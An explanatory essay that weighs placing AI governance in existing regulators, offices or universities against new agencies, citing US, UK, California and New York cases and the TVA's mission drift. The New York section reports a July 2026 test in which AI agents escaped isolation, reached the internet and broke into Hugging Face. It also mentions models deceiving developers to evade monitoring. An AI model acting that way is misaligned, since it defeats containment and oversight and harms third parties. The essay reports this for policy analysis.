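# Adding AI governance to existing regulators and universities: whether it works and what is lost

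## The options: expand an existing institution, add an office to one, or build a new body

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, tests and institutions that governments and others use to try to control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the work has gone to existing institutions. Governments have given it to ministries, security agencies and the regulators of particular industries, and universities have set up centres for it alongside their older departments. The usual reason is that these institutions already have the expertise, legal powers and staff. The main objection is that the older institution will reshape the new task, give it too few resources, or overrule the people doing it.

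A government that wants frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, tested before release must decide who should test them. The United States produced several answers between June and December 2026. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones a voluntary testing scheme covers. Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence requirement.

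By early December Congress had three other plans before it, one still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explained that each would put a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would have government testers work inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. That same week, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

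### Six jobs and what each one needs

Part of the difficulty is that "governing AI" covers at least six jobs. Research examines how models behave and how to measure that behavior. Testing applies those measurements to a particular model. Standard-setting defines which results are good enough. Licensing determines whether a company may build or release a model. Enforcement makes companies comply through fines, lawsuits or orders to stop. Incident reporting collects accounts of failures so that regulators and other companies can act on them.

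One institution can hold several of these jobs, and people disagree about which ones it should combine. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that under the June order the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, with no outside party equipped to catch its errors. Senator Maria Cantwell would split the work. Under her framework, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, would write the standards, and an independent audit would check each model against them before release. A draft House bill that the Washington Examiner described in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* would divide the work differently.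 The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would receive accident reports and license the auditors, which is a much weaker control than licensing the models.

Legal power matters most for licensing and enforcement, which can't work without it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026) reported a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A university laboratory could not issue such an order, however good its engineers. Incident reporting probably needs some legal force too, since companies have little to gain from reporting their own failures voluntarily.

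A government body can test AI models under a legal mandate or with the companies' consent. The European Union's AI Act gave its AI Office a mandate to evaluate general-purpose models, while the American and British governments relied on voluntary commitments from companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes this difference. A body that relies on consent can lose access. Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test their new models. Private testers also depend on the companies' goodwill for access, and sometimes for money, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Most of them get only "black-box" access, meaning that they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot inspect its workings.

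Secret information matters for a narrower set of tests. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know what kind of help would be useful, and governments classify much of that knowledge. OpenAI, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, listed classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing among the things that no private company can replicate. OpenAI has an interest in who regulates it, but the point doesn't depend on its word. Companies also have secrets, so any tester with deep access must be able to keep unreleased models safe. Car safety testing is simpler in this respect. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story run by ABC News, compares AI testing with the work of federal researchers who run cars into walls, analyse the crash data and share it with the public.

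Research, testing and standard-setting all depend on people who understand frontier models, and governments compete for those people with the companies that build the models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) claims that regulators can mandate an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one. This is a premise of the paper's case for its own method of filling that gap, not a measurement of what regulators know. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats writing a test and running it as separate tasks, though the boundary between them is blurred. A government short of engineers could therefore buy tests and run them itself.

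Regulators have legal powers, security agencies have classified information, and a large share of the engineers work for the companies being tested. These three resources are seldom found in one institution, and every arrangement for combining them leaves something out.

### Seven arrangements, from nearest the host to farthest

A host is an existing agency, ministry or university that takes on AI governance work. A hosted body is an office, centre or institute that does this work inside a host and depends on it for money, staff rules or leadership. The main arrangements are roughly as follows.

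1. Existing powers applied to AI. Officials use the law they already have and create nothing. The June order, for example, tells the attorney general to prioritise existing fraud and computer-crime statutes against people who use AI to break into computers.
2. More staff or money for an existing agency. The British government announced extra funding for its regulators in February 2024, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, records.
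3. A new office inside an agency. The Commerce Department's testing centre opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now bears the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).
4. A semi-autonomous body, which has its own management but works for government under a long-term agreement. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the Pentagon, runs centres of this kind.
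5. A separate agency, with its own head, budget and mandate, a mandate being the task that a law, executive order or charter gives an institution. The US Environmental Protection Agency is one.
6. An industry-funded body under a regulator. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) takes up a proposal to copy it for the private evaluators of AI models.
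7. A university centre. The Oxford Martin School at the University of Oxford, which published the paper by Thurnherr and colleagues, does policy research of this sort.

The types are ordered by their distance from a government host, though a university centre, at the far end, still has the university as its host. The types also overlap. Carnegie Mellon University runs the Software Engineering Institute, which is both a university centre and a semi-autonomous, federally funded research centre. Even a "new" agency is seldom entirely new. Spencer Kelly's student paper *Paths to an AI Agency* traces the origins of the Environmental Protection Agency and several others, and concludes that governments tend to assemble agencies from units they already have.

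The list excludes auditors hired by the AI companies themselves, because no public institution hosts their work. Such auditors raise the question of who pays, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) begins its discussion of financial independence with the separation of payer from evaluator. Other industries faced the choice between public and private testers before AI did, and Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) draw on nine of their evaluation regimes in *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*.

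### An early statement of the trade-off

The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (June 2023) compares three locations for a new AI authority: a standalone agency, an office inside an existing body such as the Department of Commerce or the Federal Trade Commission, and a unit in the president's executive office. The memo was published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technology and national security.

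Adding an office to an existing department saves time and money because the department already has personnel, computing and legal services. The office can also draw on the department's authority to write and enforce rules. But the department may press the office to "conform the new mission to pre-existing mandates and capacities", and other agencies may stop treating the office as neutral because it belongs to one department.

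A standalone agency would keep expertise and institutional memory in one place, and its work could not be neglected among a busy department's other duties. It would also cost the most and take the longest to set up, and it would take regulation away from agencies that know their own industries. The White House unit would be neutral among the departments but could not regulate anyone directly or compel independent agencies to follow its guidance.

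The memo also compares ways to staff the authority, wherever it is housed. Permanent employees have fewer conflicts of interest but cost more and may lose touch with the industry. Fellows on rotation from companies and universities bring current knowledge but take it with them when they leave, possibly to a competitor of the firm whose model they have just reviewed. Part-time contractors cost less than either, though they may not supply enough hours for a difficult review. A federally funded research centre keeps its expertise for longer but may not cost less. Industry fees could help pay for permanent staff, but the authority might then come to cater to the companies paying them.

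The memo contains no case studies or cost figures, so it is best read as a list of predictions. At least one is open to dispute, because Stix (2021) had already suggested in *Foundations for the future* that building a new institution might be quicker and cheaper than spending time and political goodwill on changing an old one. Stix gives no cost figures either. Which option is quicker and cheaper presumably depends on how much of the existing institution would have to change.

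### Regulating uses and regulating models

The memo starts from the premise that governments should regulate AI by sector and outcome, and much of the later disagreement is about that premise. If a hospital buys software that reads scans, a medical regulator can check it as a medical device. Lending law applies when a bank uses a model to decide on a loan. In both cases the regulator examines a specific use of AI, and needs to know at least as much about medicine or lending as about AI. Sector regulators, which are agencies responsible for one industry or kind of harm, are well placed to do this.

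Sector regulators are a worse fit for general-purpose models than for AI built for a single use. The same model can summarise a medical scan, draft a loan letter and look for security flaws in a bank's software, and its developer finishes training it before anyone knows all its uses. Regulating development means requiring the developer to test for dangerous abilities, report training runs or wait for permission, and no sector regulator specialises in this.

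The British government's white paper of March 2023 focused regulation on "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" and judged specific action on general-purpose models premature. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, replied that this would mean "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". By February 2024 ministers accepted that the most capable models might need binding rules, but they continued to regulate AI by sector for the time being.

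The European Union went further. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that legislators first wrote the AI Act around uses of AI, then added duties for general-purpose models and stricter ones for models that might pose systemic risk. The initial threshold for the stricter tier was 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps) used in training, which only a handful of models had crossed. In the United States, OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the political mood turned against regulation. The SAFE AI Act goes beyond all of these because it would regulate models even if nobody outside the company used them. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

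Supporters of regulating AI models argue that the rules would affect very few companies, because the most capable models need so much computing power. Critics reply that such rules would centralise power and direct attention to speculative dangers. A fixed computing threshold can also become outdated, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities with less computing.

Agencies that know how an industry uses AI are strong candidates to govern it if the danger lies in those uses. If the danger lies in the model itself, that knowledge counts for less, and a government has to choose an institution on other grounds. Two people can therefore agree about what an agency is good at and still disagree about whether it should govern AI.

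### Five possible losses

When a host institution takes on AI work, at least five things can be lost: focus, money and staff, independence, openness, and survival. Losing one does not always mean losing the others, and each is a loss only compared with an alternative, such as a separate agency or no institution at all.

Focus is the match between a body's mandate and how its staff spend their time. A change of focus is not always for the worse. The British taskforce that became UK AISI began in 2023 with £100 million and a brief that included building national AI capability and spreading adoption, but ministers redirected it to safety within months.

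Useful signs of how well resourced an AI office is include how its budget compares with those of similar bodies, how many posts are unfilled, how many people have left, and whether the host institution can move its staff to other work. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

Independence means that a body's findings and decisions are protected from those who could gain by changing them, whether a president, a parent agency, a funder or an industry. The practical test is who can alter or withhold a result before it is published. Independence can conflict with the previous item. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the office would mute unwelcome findings, while others thought closeness to the president might bring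 the centre prominence and more money.

CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and in September CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed public test of weapons knowledge could itself teach people about weapons, so only secrecy beyond what the task requires counts as a loss of openness.

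A body survives if it outlasts a change of president, minister or budget with its task intact. Its name is a poor guide to whether it has survived, since an office can keep its name and lose its work, or the reverse. Stix points out that institutions are hard to change once established, so a body built to withstand the next government will also be hard to correct if its founders gave it the wrong task.

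## The case for using the agencies that already exist

Governments accept the risk of these losses because they expect something in return. The argument for giving AI to existing agencies has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most harms from AI occur in sectors that already have a regulator.
2. Those regulators' legal powers already cover AI.
3. Knowledge of a sector is harder to acquire than knowledge of AI.
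4. Existing agencies can act now, while a new one would take years to build.
5. Governments should therefore enlarge the existing agencies instead of building a new one.

Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) argue for using existing agencies in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They base most of the argument on a single case, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States. They defend the conclusion only for the near term and accept that some AI systems may need new law. Two of them also wrote a shorter version for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*.

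### Harms inside and outside regulated sectors

Most uses of AI fall within an industry, and in the United States nearly every major industry has a federal regulator. Corrigan and Daniels add that no single set of rules could suit every use, because good rules depend on the details of the use as much as on the technology. An error that would be a nuisance in a film recommendation could kill people in an autopilot, and the aviation regulator is the agency most likely to know which autopilot errors are dangerous.

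The premise is weakest for AI abilities that are not specific to one industry. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A criminal could use it against banks, hospitals or airlines. Each has a regulator that could respond, but those regulators are responsible for the possible victims, and none of them is responsible for the model.

Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments. This is sensible advice, but it applies only after a model is released, and the regulator's authority over banks does not extend to the developer's decision to launch.

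Harm can also come before a launch. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model had no customers yet and was not part of any product, so it is hard to name a sector regulator that would have been responsible for it. The NSA tests models for hacking ability under the June order, but it is not a sector regulator.

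The first premise therefore holds for most uses of AI but fails for at least one of the most dangerous abilities. It is probably true if "most harms" refers to the number of incidents, because everyday errors in lending, hiring and medicine are far more common than attacks by escaped agents. Nobody knows whether it is true if the phrase refers to the amount of damage AI could do.

### Powers that already reach AI

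Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, stated the second premise in 2023: "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." The reasoning is that most statutes prohibit a harm without listing the tools that might cause it. A company that deceives its customers with a cloned voice breaks the same law as one that deceives them by letter.

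Other American regulators took the same view. Sitaraman and Eyre collected several examples in a 2023 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy programme. The Consumer Product Safety Commission concluded that a consumer product with machine learning in it is still a consumer product, and so falls within its authority. The head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau intended to apply existing rules to AI in lending and home appraisals.

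In aviation, for example, the FAA could regulate a flight management system that uses machine learning without any change in the law. A flight management system is the set of linked computers that handle navigation and performance from take-off to landing. Today's systems follow fixed aerodynamic models, and the pilot has to step in when conditions fall outside them. A trained system might handle more of those conditions by itself. Federal law makes the FAA responsible for "prescribing minimum standards required in the interest of safety for appliances", as well as for aircraft, engines and propellers. This wording covers the equipment whatever technology it uses.

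The FAA has two main powers it could use, the first of which is certification. The agency sets safety standards, approves the design and production of aircraft and their components, and certifies that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. An aircraft cannot legally take off without that certificate, so the FAA could stop aircraft with unsafe AI components from flying. It could also set performance standards for AI tools and limit where on an aircraft a manufacturer may use them.

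The FAA's second power is over pilots. It licenses them and approves their training, including the courses that manufacturers must develop for each new aircraft, so it could require pilots to learn how an AI system behaves and when to distrust it. The 737 Max shows why this training matters. Boeing changed the aircraft's flight software in ways that made it harder for pilots to override, without adequate notice or training. According to Corrigan and colleagues, the changes played a direct role in two fatal accidents, in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had both powers at the time, so legal authority does not guarantee good supervision.

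The law uses different wording for air traffic control. It allows the FAA's administrator to "develop, alter, test, and evaluate systems, procedures, facilities, and devices," and also provides for research on how computer-aided decisions affect controllers' work. Corrigan and colleagues found few or no rules that mention AI in aviation, but concluded that these powers could support governing AI in air traffic control, perhaps with amendments. They also concluded that the FAA would probably need no further powers for AI on board aircraft.

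### Where aircraft certification does not fit

The FAA's methods are a bigger problem than its powers. Its process for approving software relies on "repeatable and deterministic results", tracing the system back to its requirements, and repeatable tests across the typical range of inputs. This process suits conventional flight software because engineers write down what each function must do, write code to do it, and test the code against the requirement.

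A system trained on data is much harder to check in this way. Its behaviour comes largely from its training, so an engineer who finds an error may have no written requirement to trace it to. The system may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to the pilot, because of a detail that only the system detects. A successful test in one situation is then weak evidence about the other. The system's behaviour also depends on the quality of its training data, which the FAA's certification practices did not take into account.

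Until the FAA has better methods, it can either refuse to certify such a component or certify it with tests that may miss the important failures. In August 2022, the agency shared a research plan on certifying AI. It was still working with NASA on the software process for air traffic control when the CSET study appeared in July 2024.

Aviation is also a favourable case for the second premise, because the FAA can stop a product before anyone uses it. Many agencies can act only after something has gone wrong. Corrigan and Daniels expect most regulators that examine their statutes to find that they can make rules for AI, but few have published such an examination. President Trump ordered agencies to review their powers over AI in 2019, and the Department of Health and Human Services was one of the few to respond. In *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial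 Intelligence* (2024), the Center for American Progress noted that nobody had yet made a comprehensive survey of these powers.

Courts may also disagree with an agency about what its statute covers. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Corrigan and Daniels think this strengthens the case for using existing powers, because agencies would not have to spend money on new regulatory processes that someone might challenge in court. It could equally weaken the case, because a new statute that names AI would leave judges less to interpret.

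### Sector knowledge and AI knowledge

For the third premise, Corrigan and colleagues argue that it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about aviation, medicine, banking and every other industry that uses AI. This is plausible, since one body of knowledge about AI would be useful to dozens of agencies. They offer it as a judgment and do not measure how long either kind of training takes.

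The answer probably depends on the job. An inspector who applies an established standard to an AI component may need only a short course. But someone has to write the standard first, which requires deep knowledge of both fields. Corrigan and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not appear to employ the experts it would need for this. The agency has handled earlier shortages by passing certification work to outside parties, and watchdog groups have warned for years that it supervises them poorly. For general-purpose models, where sector knowledge matters less, the premise may even be backwards.

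Sitaraman and Eyre looked at the shortage across the federal government. They reject the claim, common among technology executives, that nobody in government understands AI. Their finding is that far too few people do, and that the offices employing them do not always coordinate their work. In 2020, 64 of 142 non-military agencies had experimented with algorithms. The main sources of outside help were small:

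- The US Digital Service, which lent technologists to agencies, had 215 employees in January 2022. Those on its fast-track appointments could stay for four years at most, and AI appears to have been a small part of their expertise.
- The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme had 62 fellows in 25 agencies in 2020, on assignments of one or two years.
- 18F, a team of software specialists, had no budget of its own and had to charge the agencies that it helped.

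In early 2025 President Trump turned one of the three, the Digital Service, into the US DOGE Service, and the General Services Administration closed another, 18F.

One piece of testimony to Congress recommended making every agency an AI agency. There are so few specialists that dividing them among more than a hundred agencies would leave many with none. Sitaraman and Eyre proposed a central US Artificial Intelligence Service to advise agencies on AI, and a US Technology Administration to coordinate the government's technology offices. The agencies would keep their legal powers and borrow the expertise. Sitaraman and Eyre are therefore criticizing how the government supplies its regulators with experts, and their finding gives little support to the idea of a single AI regulator.

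### How quickly an existing agency can act

The FAA can already refuse to certify an AI component, whereas a new agency would need a statute, a budget, a head and a staff before it could do anything. Corrigan and colleagues expect setting one up to take years, and think it would need even longer to establish itself in Washington.

The objection is that an agency with the power to act may still not act. The poor response to the 2019 order and the FAA's slow revision of its software process are signs of this. An existing agency is certainly faster than a new one at applying an old rule to a new product. Its head start is much smaller when it has to invent a testing method, since the research may take both agencies just as long.

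### Wheeler's reply

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, accepts Khan's statement but rejects the conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, he makes two objections to adding AI to existing authority. First, Congress wrote these laws for an industrial economy, and the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. Second, if the FTC, the financial regulators and the communications regulator each deal with AI in their own sectors, the country gets separate decisions instead of a national policy.

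The age of existing statutes is a weaker objection than the lack of coherence among agencies. Old statutes often cover AI because they use general words, as the FAA's case shows. But a company that sells one model to banks, hospitals and airlines could face three regulators with different ideas of adequate testing, and none of them would have the job of resolving the differences.

Wheeler proposes a specialised agency with well-paid experts. The agency would identify a risk, have its experts draft a code of conduct with experts from industry, decide whether the draft was acceptable, and punish companies that broke the code. Because industry would help write the rules, this proposal also carries a risk of capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies instead of the public.

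Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that existing agencies should regulate the uses of AI. A government could let them do that and still build a new body for frontier models. Corrigan and colleagues say that the two approaches are compatible, and most of the major frameworks they surveyed combined them. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. The FAA could keep regulating aircraft alongside such a body.

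### The British experiment

Britain based its national policy on this argument. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition and finance, to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a means of contesting decisions. It created no new regulator and at first gave the existing ones no new legal duties. In February 2024 it added £10 million in funding, a small sum to divide among several regulators.

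The policy left a gap at the development of general-purpose models, as the first premise implies it would. The new government that took office in July 2024 promised in that month's King's Speech to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. Yet in September 2026 UK AISI still depended on the companies' consent. Data protection and financial regulators could not fill the gap, because their powers concern what companies do with personal data or money.

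### California: an emergency office

Two American states have tried to close the same gap without creating a separate agency. Each imposed new duties on frontier developers and assigned an existing body to administer them.

California enacted *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on the risks of new models. An existing agency, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It also receives confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks that large developers see in their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings. The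 attorney general, not the emergency office, seeks the penalties.

Legislators presumably chose the office because it already coordinates the state's response to disasters. That experience is well suited to handling incident reports, but less obviously useful for judging a company's assessment of whether its unreleased model could escape control. Judging those assessments requires the kind of specialist Sitaraman and Eyre found to be scarce.

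California's SB 53 did not cover the first serious incident, the OpenAI attack of July, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called the outcome a mistake.

The wording of New York's similar law shows how such a law can fail to cover an attack like this. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one involving more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring may also qualify, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody could meet none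 of these tests. A new agency with the same mandate would have had the same gap, so this failure is evidence against the law's drafting, not against giving the job to an existing agency.

Little else is publicly known about the emergency office's performance. Its first summary of incidents is due in 2027 and will not name the models involved (Johnson, 2025, CalMatters). The main public complaint under the law so far concerns disclosure. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), which suggests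 the governor no longer thought disclosure and incident reports were enough.

### New York: a financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office reports to the head of that department.

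The office has more power than its Californian counterpart. Developers must report a critical safety incident to it within 72 hours. Large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The office cannot reject a statement because the model is dangerous, so this is registration rather than licensing. But it can write rules, consider further reporting requirements, and fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the law's main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

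The official reason for choosing New York's Department of Financial Services explains only part of the decision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the final version of the RAISE Act moved the reports from the attorney general to the department to align with California. But California had chosen an emergency office, and New York's bill had already included one. An earlier version gave the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, along with the attorney general, access to companies' full safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

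The financial department's existing methods may be a better explanation. Financial regulators routinely register companies, charge them for their own supervision and handle confidential filings. Narayan adds that an existing platform for financial regulators could let states share confidential AI safety reports securely. None of this gives the department knowledge of frontier models. The law firm Alston & Bird observed that the department now oversees large AI developers that have nothing to do with financial services.

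New York therefore had to recruit. Hochul proposed the office in January 2026 as the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT). It got its first full-time employee on 21 September, almost six months after the law was finalized (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law and was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

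Six months to a first hire is slow for an arrangement whose main attraction is speed, though a separate agency might well have taken longer. The department could supply legal powers, a fee system and a chain of command almost at once, but it had no ready supply of AI specialists to transfer. The state looked outside the department for independent testing of frontier models. On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched a safety centre that will draw on expertise from institutions across New York, as PYMNTS reported in *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026).

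## Mission drift: how a new task is reshaped by its host

New York's AI office will treat AI developers much as its parent department treats banks, but only because the RAISE Act requires it to. It would be mission drift if, after ten years, the office's staff checked only whether each developer's filing was complete and no longer read the risk summaries for signs of danger, even though the legislature had never chosen that change.

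Mission drift is a gradual change in what a body does, away from its mandate, that nobody with authority over the mandate decided. A new method that serves the mandate equally well is not drift, however strange it looks to the founders. Nor is a change that a legislature or minister makes openly, even a foolish one. Several neighbouring terms are easy to confuse with it:

| Term | What changes | Who decides |
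|---|---|---|
| Mission drift | The body's work moves away from its mandate | Nobody with authority over the mandate |
| Redirection | The task itself | Those entitled to change it, openly |
| Capture | Whose interests a regulator serves | Usually nobody openly, but the regulated firms gain |
| Mission creep | The number of tasks, which keeps growing | Sometimes nobody, sometimes the body's owners, one task at a time |
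| Goal displacement | Following the rules becomes the aim | Nobody; training and habit produce it |

These overlap. A captured regulator has usually drifted as well, but a body can drift without any firm gaining from it.

The sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality". An organisation needs its staff to act predictably, so it trains and rewards them for following rules. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake and follow them even in cases the rule-makers never foresaw, where doing so defeats the rules' purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Officials ruled that Balchen could not become an American citizen because the American expedition had taken him out of the country and broken his five years of continuous residence. This was goal displacement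 but not mission drift, because the officials were still doing the job the law gave them, although they did it badly.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The classic study of drift is the sociologist Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to develop a poor river basin that reached into seven southern states. The statute listed six purposes, only one of which mentioned electricity. The others included flood control, reforestation, the proper use of marginal land, and the economic and social well-being of the people living there.

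The Tennessee Valley Authority was a new federal body in a region wary of federal power, and private electricity companies were fighting it in court. Its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, a policy they called the "grass roots" approach. For farming, this meant the land-grant colleges, the state universities that taught agriculture. Each ran an extension service that placed advisers, called county agents, in rural counties. The colleges had expertise and staff, and farmers trusted them. Governments now give similar reasons for assigning AI governance to existing agencies.

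The TVA had three directors, and Harcourt Morgan took charge of farm matters. Morgan was a university president and former dean of agriculture, as Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* recounts. Many of the TVA's own agricultural staff came from the same extension services. Selznick traced several results:

- The farm programme became largely a matter of testing fertiliser on demonstration farms, which the county agents ran. The agents dealt mostly with established landowners, so tenants and poorer farmers got much less out of it. The TVA signed agreements with the white land-grant colleges and left out the Black ones.
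- The agricultural staff resisted the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration, two other federal agencies that the colleges regarded as rivals. The second of these existed to help poor farmers.
- At Norris, its first major dam, the TVA bought the whole shoreline of the reservoir for public use. The agricultural staff wanted land to stay in private hands, and the TVA moved towards buying as little as it could.

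The colleges gained, as did landowners near the water and the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers with close ties to the extension services. In return, the TVA's farm allies defended it in Congress and left its electricity programme alone. Tenants, Black farmers and the TVA's own foresters and conservationists lost out as a result of this bargain.

Selznick called the process cooptation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to ward off a threat from them. Formal cooptation gives outsiders a title or a committee seat. It shares the symbols and chores of authority "but without an actual transfer of power", a phrase Hinings and colleagues quote from the book. Informal cooptation does transfer power, and it stays informal because the organisation could not easily defend it in public. The colleges had real power over farm policy,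 while the farmers' associations that the TVA set up in the counties had much less, the reverse of what the organisation chart showed.

Selznick spent about a year in the valley in 1942 and 1943, interviewing staff and reading internal files. He compared the official doctrine with particular decisions and looked for disputes over them between the TVA's own departments. This is strong evidence that the TVA's conduct differed from its stated aims, but weaker evidence that the deal with the colleges caused the difference, because he had no similar agency without such a deal to compare it with. A federal farm programme in the South of the 1930s might have favoured white landowners whoever ran it.

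*Power Plays* (1997), Richard Colignon's historical reanalysis, disputes this explanation and gives more weight to New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination". Two of the three directors, Harcourt Morgan and David Lilienthal, regularly outvoted the third, Arthur Morgan, until President Roosevelt dismissed him in 1938. If particular people fought for these policies and won, "drift" may understate how deliberate the change was.

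The board openly chose to work through the colleges, so that choice was not drift under this definition. But Congress never told the TVA to neglect poor farmers or keep a sister agency out of the valley, and no director had the right to drop a purpose from the statute. Those consequences count as drift, even though Harcourt Morgan may have foreseen and welcomed some of them.

### How a host changes a task

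The TVA case contains at least four mechanisms, which usually work together.

The first way a host reshapes a new task is through recruitment. It hires and promotes people by its own standards, and they bring their profession's idea of the job with them. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gives the example of the Federal Trade Commission. Its lawyers and economists enforced the same law, but the lawyers tended to favour cases of clear misconduct that they could take to trial, while the economists wanted large cases about the structure of whole industries. An AI office full of lawyers would probably come to treat its task as compliance, and one full of engineers would treat it as testing.

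Staff then translate the new task into work they already know how to do. A county agent can arrange a fertiliser demonstration more easily than carry out an instruction as vague as "the proper use of marginal lands". Tom Burns and George Stalker found a similar problem in *The Management of Innovation* (1961), their study of Scottish and English companies that tried to enter electronics after the war. Hinings and colleagues note that one such attempt involved turning makers of wooden railway ties into makers of computer components. Firms with fixed ranks and procedures often tried to fit the new work into them, and managers whose standing depended on the old arrangement defended it. Burns did not think this was inevitable, because the same internal struggles sometimes made radical change possible.

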